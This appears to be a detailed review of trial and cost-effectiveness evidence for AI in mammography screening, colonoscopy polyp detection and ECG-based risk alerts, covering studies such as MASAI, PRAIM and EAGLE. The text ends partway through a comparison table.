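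Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied about 429,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by almost 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, though that increase could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall. NEJM Clinician reported that a follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms found a smaller drop in specificity and no gain in sensitivity.

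In these early studies, radiologists may still have been learning to use CAD, often on film. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues reported on 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the study, Fenton called on Congress to stop paying for the software. He also argued against broad spending on new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice and justifies its cost.

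### How current AI differs

Current systems learn from large collections of mammograms with known diagnoses, and their accuracy is comparable to that of radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that did better on its own than 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test cases. In a review of 16 studies, AI was more accurate than radiologists reading test cases, but only about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the mammograms in ordinary screening. Test cases may therefore exaggerate AI's advantage.

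Current AI can score the whole examination, which matters more for costs. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a clinic can use the score to decide which mammograms need only one reader. American radiologists using computer-aided detection (CAD) still had to read every mammogram themselves, so the software added a fee without reducing their work.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

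The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

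| Score | Risk | Radiologists | AI marks suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | No |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | Yes |
| 10 | High | Two | Yes |

The radiologists could see the score from the start because the researchers wanted them to look harder at high-risk mammograms and be slower to recall women with low scores (call them back for more tests). The marks stayed hidden until a radiologist had finished reading the images without them, which let radiologists form their own view first.

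The system also flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that keeping false positives low depended on radiologists dismissing many of the AI's warnings.

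### More cancers found with less reading

The table combines the detection results from 2025 with the two-year follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
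| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. False positives barely increased, although they usually rise when screening finds more cancers. About 31% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 26% in the group screened without AI.

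The benefit may have grown during the trial. Sánchez notes that after the first 80,033 women, the increase in detection was only about 20% and not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the system and came to trust it more, though chance could also explain the change.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. Most of these were no more than 20 mm across and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they started, usually a milk duct. The number of cancers larger than 20 mm was about the same with AI (44) as without it (48). If the AI is finding cancers earlier, fewer large ones should turn up at the next round of screening.

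### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some grow too fast to have been visible on an earlier mammogram, some don't show up on X-rays, and some are visible but the radiologist misses them. Interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

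The number of interval cancers is closer to a patient outcome than the number of cancers found at screening. A screening programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless disease, but that would not reduce interval cancers, which usually come to light because they cause symptoms. Interval cancers are still a surrogate outcome, because a woman may do well after one or die of a cancer found at screening.

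MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It mainly aimed to show that using AI, with one radiologist instead of two reading most mammograms, did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than in the comparison group. The actual rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that range is just below the 20% limit, so the result met the standard for non-inferiority.

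Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't establish that AI prevents any missed cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

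More accurate software may not lower the interval cancer rate much further. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as the older version's 45.0%.

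### Deaths, overdiagnosis and later rounds

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 paper by an expert panel, interprets MASAI's extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive. Other results from the trial give this view some support. There was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind that doctors most worry about treating needlessly, and screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI, compared with six without. Triple-negative cancers are aggressive, so finding them early could matter a great deal.

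Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which look least aggressive under the microscope. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. If AI had only brought forward diagnoses that would otherwise have come within two years, the totals would be about equal. The 65 extra cancers must therefore be some mixture of chance, overdiagnosis and slower-growing disease that would have been diagnosed later, and measuring sensitivity doesn't distinguish between them.

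The next round of screening should show whether the number of cancers found in the comparison group starts to catch up, as it would if the extra cancers had simply been found earlier. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

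MASAI has not shown whether AI prevents deaths. The researchers chose the number of participants needed to compare interval cancers, but deaths from breast cancer are rarer and take longer to appear. Many Swedish regions have also begun using AI in screening. If women in the comparison group are screened with AI at their next appointment, any difference in deaths will be smaller and harder to detect.

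The MASAI trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Swedish radiologists also recall very few women, about 2% in this trial. When the final results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening that had reported results, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* noted. A trial in a country that recalls more women would show whether the same approach works there.

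### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, the largest study in routine screening. It covered about 462,000 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI, made by the German company Vara, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for about 1.5% that looked highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

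In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

The adjustment matters because women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged normal with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for examining suspicious images. The comparison group therefore had a larger share of difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to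 change their planned analysis.

To address this, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given which radiologists were reading it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
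| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a clear increase in recalls into a small decrease. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and a check with a made-up intervention found almost no effect, as it should. But no adjustment can correct for reasons the researchers didn't record. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding that AI increases detection, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

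The study by Eisemann and colleagues also raises more concern about overdiagnosis. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and invasive cancers from 4.8 to 5.2, so over half of the extra cancers were in situ. The rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The researchers say two to three years of follow-up will be needed to see whether interval cancers fall.

### How much time radiologists save

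MASAI's 44% reduction is in the number of readings. The reduction in reading time was probably smaller, because the AI removed second readings of low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, which are likely to be quicker than average. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag.

Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates how Norway's breast radiologists spent their time in 2024, when they screened about 247,000 women. At one minute per reading, more than the measured average of 41 seconds, reading took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of their working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years, or 4.5%.

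Extra recalls can cancel out this saving because each one takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recalls would take 10.8 person-years instead of 6.2, and the extra 4.6 would be more than AI saves. Based on the same figures, AI would no longer save time overall once the recall rate reached just under 5%.

MASAI was well within that limit. At Norwegian speeds, its 48,444 fewer readings would save about 807 hours. The 83 extra recalls would take 83 hours, and 65 extra meetings to discuss difficult cases would take about 14. That leaves a net saving of about 710 hours for 53,000 women, a little over half of one radiologist's working year. This would help a clinic that can't fill its posts, but it wouldn't change the cost of screening much. Hovda and colleagues conclude that AI's main benefit may be finding more cancers.

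### A Swedish model in which AI pays for itself

Whether AI lowers spending depends mostly on what happens after the mammogram. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, simulated 1,000 women from the age of 40 until death, with screening every two years until 74. Each year, a woman in the model can stay healthy, develop cancer at one of several stages, get worse or die. The model includes the health system's costs and assumes that a second radiologist reads the mammograms that the AI system Transpara scores from 8 to 10.

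In the model, each reading by a radiologist costs €2.7 and the AI licence costs €1.9 per mammogram. The AI removes the second reading for 70% of mammograms, which saves an average of €1.9 across all mammograms, the same as the licence fee. Over the women's lifetimes, screening costs €552 more with AI than without it.

AI saves money because women whose cancers are found earlier need less expensive care, which cuts treatment costs by €59,872. Overall, AI saves about €59,000 out of €3.5 million and adds 10.8 QALYs, or about four days of healthy life per woman. When Lyth and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times, varying the inputs within their likely ranges, AI improved health and lowered costs in 95% of the runs.

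They also tried relying on AI more heavily. When one radiologist read every mammogram with AI, screening became €8,439 cheaper than the standard two readings, but the health gain fell to 8.8 QALYs. When AI alone handled mammograms with scores up to 7 and one radiologist read the rest, screening was €29,376 cheaper, and the gain fell to 5.2 QALYs.

All of these results depend on the assumption that every extra cancer the AI finds would otherwise have become an interval cancer. This now looks too optimistic. It makes interval cancers fall by about half in the model, but in MASAI's final results, published after the model, they fell by 12%, which could be due to chance. The assumption also rules out overdiagnosis. Varying the inputs 1,000 times doesn't test the assumption, because every run includes it.

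As a rough guide, if the treatment savings shrink in proportion to the fall in interval cancers, they would be about €15,000 per 1,000 women, still more than the extra €552. But in the model, treating a cancer costs about €12,700 in the first year, so one overdiagnosed woman per 1,000 would offset most of those savings. AI could still be cost-effective in Sweden, but whether it saves money is much less certain.

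### Why AI alone cost more in Singapore

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled 10,000 women from the age of 50, with 40% attending screening. It compared mammogram readings by two radiologists, by one radiologist with an AI called FxMammo, and by the AI alone. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, another radiologist decided. Costs are in Singapore dollars.

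| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| Cost per mammogram | $110 | $97.50 | $80 |
| Cancers found at screening | 343 | 349 | 372 |
| False positives | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| Total cost | $19.18 million | $18.86 million | $20.53 million |
| Extra QALYs | – | 15.9 | 72.0 |

Having AI alone read mammograms cost the least per mammogram but the most in total. Compared with using two radiologists, it saved $30 on each of about 38,600 mammograms, or roughly $1.2 million before discounting future costs. But it also produced 2,335 more false positives, and the follow-up scans and biopsies helped raise total spending by $1.35 million. False positives and spending both fell when a radiologist was involved.

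When the researchers varied each input by 10%, specificity had the largest effect on the result for both uses of AI. For a single radiologist working with AI, the change in specificity was enough to turn a saving into an extra cost. Sensitivity mattered less because few of the women screened have cancer.

Goh, Lim and colleagues estimate that moving from one radiologist with AI to AI alone costs about $29,700 for each additional QALY, below the $50,000 they treat as acceptable in Singapore. On cost-effectiveness alone, AI without a radiologist would therefore be the better choice. They still favour keeping a radiologist, partly because false positives cause anxiety and needless biopsies. Their model does not put a value on the distress of a false alarm or on all the harm of overdiagnosis. It also takes the AI's accuracy from validation studies instead of a screening trial, and a small error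 in specificity could change the result.

The results of other models depend on how a country uses AI. Lyth and colleagues describe a British model in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and found slightly fewer cancers, so both spending and QALYs fell. In a US model that Goh, Lim and colleagues discuss, AI helped radiologists read three-dimensional mammograms. It added about three QALYs per 1,000 women at a cost of roughly $936,000, or $303,279 per QALY. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, so AI has no second reading to replace, and the software and extra follow-up add to the existing cost of screening.

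## Colonoscopy: more polyps found and more follow-up examinations

In colonoscopy, as in American mammography, AI has no second reader to replace. An endoscopist, the clinician who does the examination, still has to carry out the whole procedure, so AI that only finds polyps can lower costs only by preventing cancers that would have been expensive to treat. Randomised trials show that endoscopists generally find more polyps with AI. It is much less certain that their patients get less cancer, and three expert panels each reached a different conclusion from nearly the same evidence.

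### What the software does and what trials count

The software analyses the live video while the endoscopist slowly withdraws the camera through the large bowel. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested a system that draws a blue box around a suspected polyp on a second screen and plays a sound. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and, if so, usually removes it immediately. A pathologist later examines it under a microscope. Finding a polyp therefore nearly always changes treatment, but it is uncertain whether removing the extra polyps helps the patient.

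Most trials report the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that can become cancer. A patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with four large ones.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) position statement *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* gives the combined results of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. An advanced polyp is large or looks more dangerous under the microscope.

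| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Patients with an advanced polyp found | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients with a polyp that could not become cancer | 34.0% | 28.8% |
| Average inspection time | 10.3 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

Results vary between trials. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, report that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 48.4% to 56.6% at 12 English hospitals. They also describe a Spanish screening programme in which endoscopists found advanced disease in 34.8% of patients when they used AI and 34.6% when they did not. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports hardly any difference in adenoma detection at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada (38.4% against 37.7%), but the trial had only 497 patients and could have missed a modest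 gain.

### Why the detection rate may mislead

The detection rate became a measure of quality because patients whose endoscopists have high rates are less likely to get cancer in the years after a colonoscopy. Hsu and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer.

That link may not hold for AI. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to use, consulted clinical experts for *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). They pointed out that the evidence for the link comes from before AI, when endoscopists probably raised their detection rates by improving their technique. Better technique brings more of the bowel wall into view, so it can reveal large polyps as well as small ones. AI can only mark what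 is already on the screen, where endoscopists seldom overlook large polyps.

Polyp size matters because few small polyps are dangerous. One expert told NICE that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm turn into cancer. The experts also worried that AI might not help with sessile serrated lesions, polyps that are hard to see and can become cancerous. NICE concluded that the detection rate is useful but that trials should report it separately for each size and type of polyp.

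### Three panels, three conclusions

No trial has measured whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer, so the panels relied on a simulation by Halvorsen and colleagues. It modelled 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 for ten years after a colonoscopy with or without AI. To estimate how many cancers finding extra adenomas would prevent, it used the observed link between endoscopists' detection rates and their patients' later cancers, a link that NICE's experts doubted.

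In *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025), the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) panel expected 11 fewer colorectal cancers and 2 fewer deaths from the disease for every 10,000 people examined, alongside the 8-point rise in the adenoma detection rate. It also expected 635 more people to have intensive surveillance, meaning earlier or more frequent follow-up colonoscopies. The cancer estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 43 fewer to 21 more, according to figures that Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas reproduce.

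The number of extra polyps found gives another way to check the estimate of 11 cancers prevented. In the pooled trials, doctors using AI found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, or 2,200 more per 10,000. If these were all under 5 mm, and fewer than 0.1% of adenomas that size become cancer, removing them would prevent about two cancers at most. To prevent 11, AI would also have to find more of the dangerous adenomas. The trials suggest that it finds about 100 additional advanced adenomas per 10,000 colonoscopies, which could make up the difference, but the Spanish trial found no such gain.

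The AGA panel made no recommendation for or against AI. It described a close trade-off, very uncertain evidence about cancer, and added costs. A week later the BMJ Rapid Recommendation panel, an international group that used the same evidence review as the AGA, advised against routine use of AI (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). ESGE voted 13 to 6 to recommend AI for screening and for follow-up of earlier polyps.

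In ESGE's ballot, members who voted in favour cared more about a chance of avoiding cancer or death than about the burden of extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. Those who voted against thought the burden mattered more because many patients would bear it, while the benefit was small and might not exist.

For one patient, the estimates imply roughly a 1 in 900 chance that AI prevents a case of bowel cancer, a 1 in 5,000 chance that it prevents a death from the disease, and a 1 in 16 chance that it leads to more intensive follow-up. Someone whose parent died of bowel cancer might accept that more readily than someone who found the laxatives and sedation miserable. The BMJ panel found no studies that had asked patients about using AI in colonoscopy, so both panels had to guess what well-informed patients would want.

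The BMJ and ESGE panels disagreed less than "for" and "against" suggest. Both made weak recommendations, which leave room for patients to choose differently. They also considered slightly different groups, since the BMJ recommendation covered people with symptoms such as bleeding and the ESGE one did not. Neither panel counted costs, and their list of outcomes left out the skill endoscopists may lose once they get used to AI.

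### Small polyps and earlier follow-up in Taiwan

Hsu and colleagues tested AI at four Taiwanese hospitals that already had high detection rates, which left less room for AI to help. They randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI between February 2022 and November 2024, and analysed 1,356 of them. About two-thirds had come because a stool test had found blood, a sign that polyps and cancer are more likely.

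Endoscopists found an adenoma in 58.5% of patients when using AI and 53.3% without it. This met the trial's main aim of showing that AI was not appreciably worse, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. The trial also had fewer patients than the researchers had calculated they needed to detect an increase.

Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. With AI, endoscopists found 0.21 more adenomas per colonoscopy, and 0.16 of these were 5 mm or smaller. They did not find significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, or significantly more advanced adenomas (0.26 per colonoscopy with AI and 0.24 without). Endoscopists at these hospitals also removed hardly any more harmless polyps with AI, although an increase is a common worry.

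Small adenomas can still bring forward a patient's next colonoscopy. Under the US guidelines, patients with one or two small adenomas can usually wait seven to ten years, while those with three or four should return in three to five. AI increased the share of patients due back in three to five years from 7.2% to 10.4%, or about 320 more per 10,000. Among patients with a positive stool test, the share rose from 7.3% to 13.2%. AI did not significantly change how many patients needed to return in three years, the interval for those at higher risk.

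Part of the burden therefore comes from the guidelines, which were written before AI made it easier to find a third or fourth tiny adenoma. Under ESGE's rules, which largely disregard small adenomas unless there are at least five, 18.4% of patients in the AI group and 17.9% of the others needed to return in three years. AGA has said that follow-up intervals need reassessing as AI finds more polyps. Longer intervals after small polyps would reduce the cost of AI without changing how well it detects polyps.

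The trial also suggests that AI might help less experienced endoscopists most. Those who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies raised their detection rate from 47.9% to 58.0% with AI, while more experienced ones showed no significant improvement. But this was an exploratory analysis, and NICE found conflicting results across studies on this question.

### Why some economic models show savings

Two American models reviewed by Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas predict that AI would save money. Areia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it would save $57 per person screened, lowering the cost from $3,400 to $3,343, and $290 million a year nationally. Thiruvengadam and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it would save $143 per person. A third model, for Hong Kong, also predicts savings (Wong, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *The Cost-Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Colonoscopy as a Primary or Secondary Screening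 Test*). Halvorsen and colleagues' European model, which the guideline panels used, predicts a much smaller health benefit.

| Model | Screening by colonoscopy | Follow-up | Effect of AI on cancers | Effect on cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | Every ten years from age 50 to 80 | To age 100 | Screening prevents 48.9% of cancers instead of 44.2% | $57 less |
| US, 2023 | From age 45 to 75 | To age 100 or death | 79 fewer per 10,000 people | $143 less |
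| Hong Kong, 2025 | From age 50 | To age 75 | 15 fewer per 10,000 people | About $100 less |
| Europe, 2025 | Once, at age 60 to 69 | Ten years | 11 fewer per 10,000 people | Not estimated |

Part of the difference comes from how many years the models cover. A small adenoma usually takes many years to become cancer, if it ever does. The European model counts the follow-up colonoscopies of the first ten years but not a cancer that AI would have prevented in year 15, so it probably understates the benefit. The American models cover a lifetime of repeated screening, so they include far more cancers that could be prevented. But their results depend more on how the extra polyps would eventually have developed, which nobody has observed.

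Thiruvengadam and colleagues also found that AI was cost-effective if it added less than $579 to the price of each colonoscopy, or if it raised the average adenoma detection rate from 26% to at least 30%. AI seems to meet both conditions easily. The trials found twice the necessary rise in detection, and NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) lists one widely used system at £1,500 a month, or £15 per colonoscopy in a room that does 100 a month. But the second condition assumes that a rise achieved with AI prevents as many cancers as the same rise achieved through better technique.

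Most of the benefit in this model comes from helping endoscopists with detection rates below 25%. When AI improved only their rates, it still prevented 67 of the 79 cancers per 10,000 people. A health system might get most of the benefit by giving AI to those endoscopists, or by training them better. The benefit would probably be much smaller at hospitals like those in the Taiwanese trial, where the detection rate without AI was already 53%.

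How each model handles follow-up colonoscopies may matter most for costs. In the 2023 American model, patients return after seven years if their adenomas were small and after three if any was advanced. Under US guidelines, some patients with several small adenomas would return sooner, so the model probably leaves out some of the follow-up that AI causes. In the Hong Kong model, AI leads to only 26 more colonoscopies per 10,000 people over 25 years, because endoscopists in that model remove polyps from the same share of patients with or without AI. In the European model, about 635 more people per 10,000 need follow-up within ten years when AI is used.

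The Hong Kong result also supports the American ones less than it appears to, because Wong and colleagues took their cancer prevention rates, 44.2% and 48.9%, from the 2022 American model and assumed that AI costs nothing. By a rough calculation, a software charge of $20 to $30 per colonoscopy would eliminate the saving.

Hong Kong prices, combined with the European estimates, give a rough idea of how surveillance could affect spending. A colonoscopy costs $1,259 in Wong and colleagues' model. If each of the 635 extra people had just one more colonoscopy, that would cost about $800,000 per 10,000 people screened. Treating a cancer costs between $17,000 and $45,000 depending on its stage, so preventing 11 would save between $190,000 and $500,000. AI would then raise spending over the ten years by $300,000 to $610,000, not counting the software, or about $28,000 to $56,000 for each cancer prevented.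 A health system might well consider that worth paying, but it isn't a saving. Under fee-for-service, the $800,000 would be income for the clinics that do the follow-up.

AI appears to add less surveillance per cancer prevented when people have a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test, as is common in Europe. More than half of these people need follow-up even without AI. For this group, the European model predicts only 82 more people per 10,000 in surveillance and 5 fewer cancers. That is about 16 extra people in surveillance per cancer prevented, compared with 58 when colonoscopy is the first test. The reduction in cancers is not statistically distinguishable from zero in either group.

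NICE commissioned its own model, in which all nine systems were cost-effective and eight were both cheaper and better than colonoscopy without AI. But the differences were small, and each system had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective. The model also left out the extra surveillance that patients with several small polyps would need. In March 2026, NICE allowed the English health service to use six systems for four years on condition that their makers collect better evidence.

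AI might save money more reliably if it could also tell harmless polyps from dangerous ones. Endoscopists could then leave some small polyps alone, and remove others and discard them without paying for a laboratory test. A Spanish model of such a system predicted savings of about €208 per patient, with 173 fewer polyp removals and 370 fewer laboratory examinations per 1,000 patients. The software isn't yet good enough to rely on. In one trial that Baydili and colleagues describe, it classified 71.6% of polyps correctly, compared with 75.2% for experienced endoscopists. NICE wants this use confined to research for now.

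### Waiting for cancer results

Only a large trial that tracks cancer cases can show whether the extra polyps found with AI matter, and one is under way. The ACCEPT trial is due to include about 220,000 people in screening programmes in Europe and Japan, assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. It will compare colorectal cancers and deaths in the two groups after ten years (OmicsDI's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*). The trial began in November 2021 and had enrolled 10,000 people by April 2024, so its long-term results are unlikely before the mid-2030s.

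Even a trial of that size may not show whether AI reduces deaths. If it recruits everyone it plans to and the main European estimate is right, there should be about 780 cancers in the AI group and 900 in the other, a difference the trial would probably detect. There would be about 143 deaths against 165, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on cancers would be harder to detect if most participants were referred after stool tests, because many such people already have cancer at their first colonoscopy.

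An effect on deaths is hard to detect even for colonoscopy itself. Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg (2026) followed 84,583 people randomly assigned to colonoscopy screening or no screening (*Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality*). After 13 years, 1.46% of the screening group and 1.80% of the other group had developed colorectal cancer, but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant (HMP Global Learning Network, *Trial Finds Single Colonoscopy Lowers CRC Incidence but Not Mortality*). AI should have a much smaller effect because it only improves an examination that people are already having.

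Some evidence is available sooner, but it is weaker. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes a study of American health records that found fewer cancers between screenings in 2022–2025, when clinics were adopting AI, than in 2015–2019. The study compared two periods rather than patients examined with and without AI, so better equipment or training could explain the difference.

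A more useful early sign would be the number of large adenomas found at a patient's next colonoscopy. A follow-up study in Hong Kong is examining whether AI lowers the risk of later advanced lesions (Find Trial's *Does AI-assisted colonoscopy lower the risk of future advanced colon lesions?*). If patients first examined with AI have as many as those examined without it, removing their extra polyps probably didn't prevent much cancer.

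## Heart disease and stroke: trials that measured deaths, treatment and spending

Trials of AI in colonoscopy will need about ten years to measure how many people get cancer. Heart disease and stroke can kill or disable people much faster, so trials can measure deaths, treatment times and spending within months. In one trial, AI alerts reduced deaths. Others found quicker or better-targeted care but no clear gain in health, and a British trial designed to show savings found none.

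### An alert that predicts death

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is quick and cheap, so hospitals already do one for many patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that uses the ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying from any cause. The trial involved 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. The physicians received the AI's report for a randomly chosen half of the patients, with a warning if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of the wider population. Hospital patients are sicker than average, so about 9% of them triggered a warning. The AI also scored the other patients' ECGs, but their physicians didn't see the results.

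Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of those in the comparison group had died, which is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with alerts. The plausible range is wide, from a 30% lower death rate to a 1% lower one. Among patients with high-risk scores, 16% died in the alert group and 23% in the comparison group, according to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a newsletter summary of the trial. That is one death avoided for about every 14 patients flagged. Most of the overall difference came from these high-risk patients, as we would expect if the warnings caused it.

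It is less clear how the warnings saved lives. Flagged patients received more intensive care when their physician saw the warning, and far fewer of them died of heart disease (0.2% against 2.4%, or one or two deaths against about 16). But that accounts for only about two of the seven percentage points between the groups' death rates, so most of the avoided deaths must have had other causes. The score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so it seems to measure how ill a patient is in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain the result. Several of them could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the AI.

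The trial is unusual because its main outcome was deaths. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had deaths as the main outcome. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found no other randomised trial whose main result was a fall in deaths.

Saving these lives may have raised spending, since intensive care is expensive. If the extra care cost $5,000 per flagged patient (a hypothetical figure), each death avoided would cost about $70,000, which many health systems would be willing to pay.

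### Finding weak hearts before symptoms appear

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. A low ejection fraction can go unnoticed for years before it leads to heart failure, and drugs can slow that process. Doctors diagnose a low ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is too expensive to give everybody. They could use an AI that spots likely cases on an ordinary ECG to decide whom to scan.

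Yao and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in the EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomly chose which of 120 American primary care teams received the AI's results, and counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trial in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. It took place in a Taiwanese hospital, among patients whose doctors weren't heart specialists. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for patients whose clinicians saw the AI's results.

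| | US primary care (22,641 patients, 90 days) | Taiwanese hospital (13,631 patients, 30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% v 1.6% | 1.5% v 1.1% |
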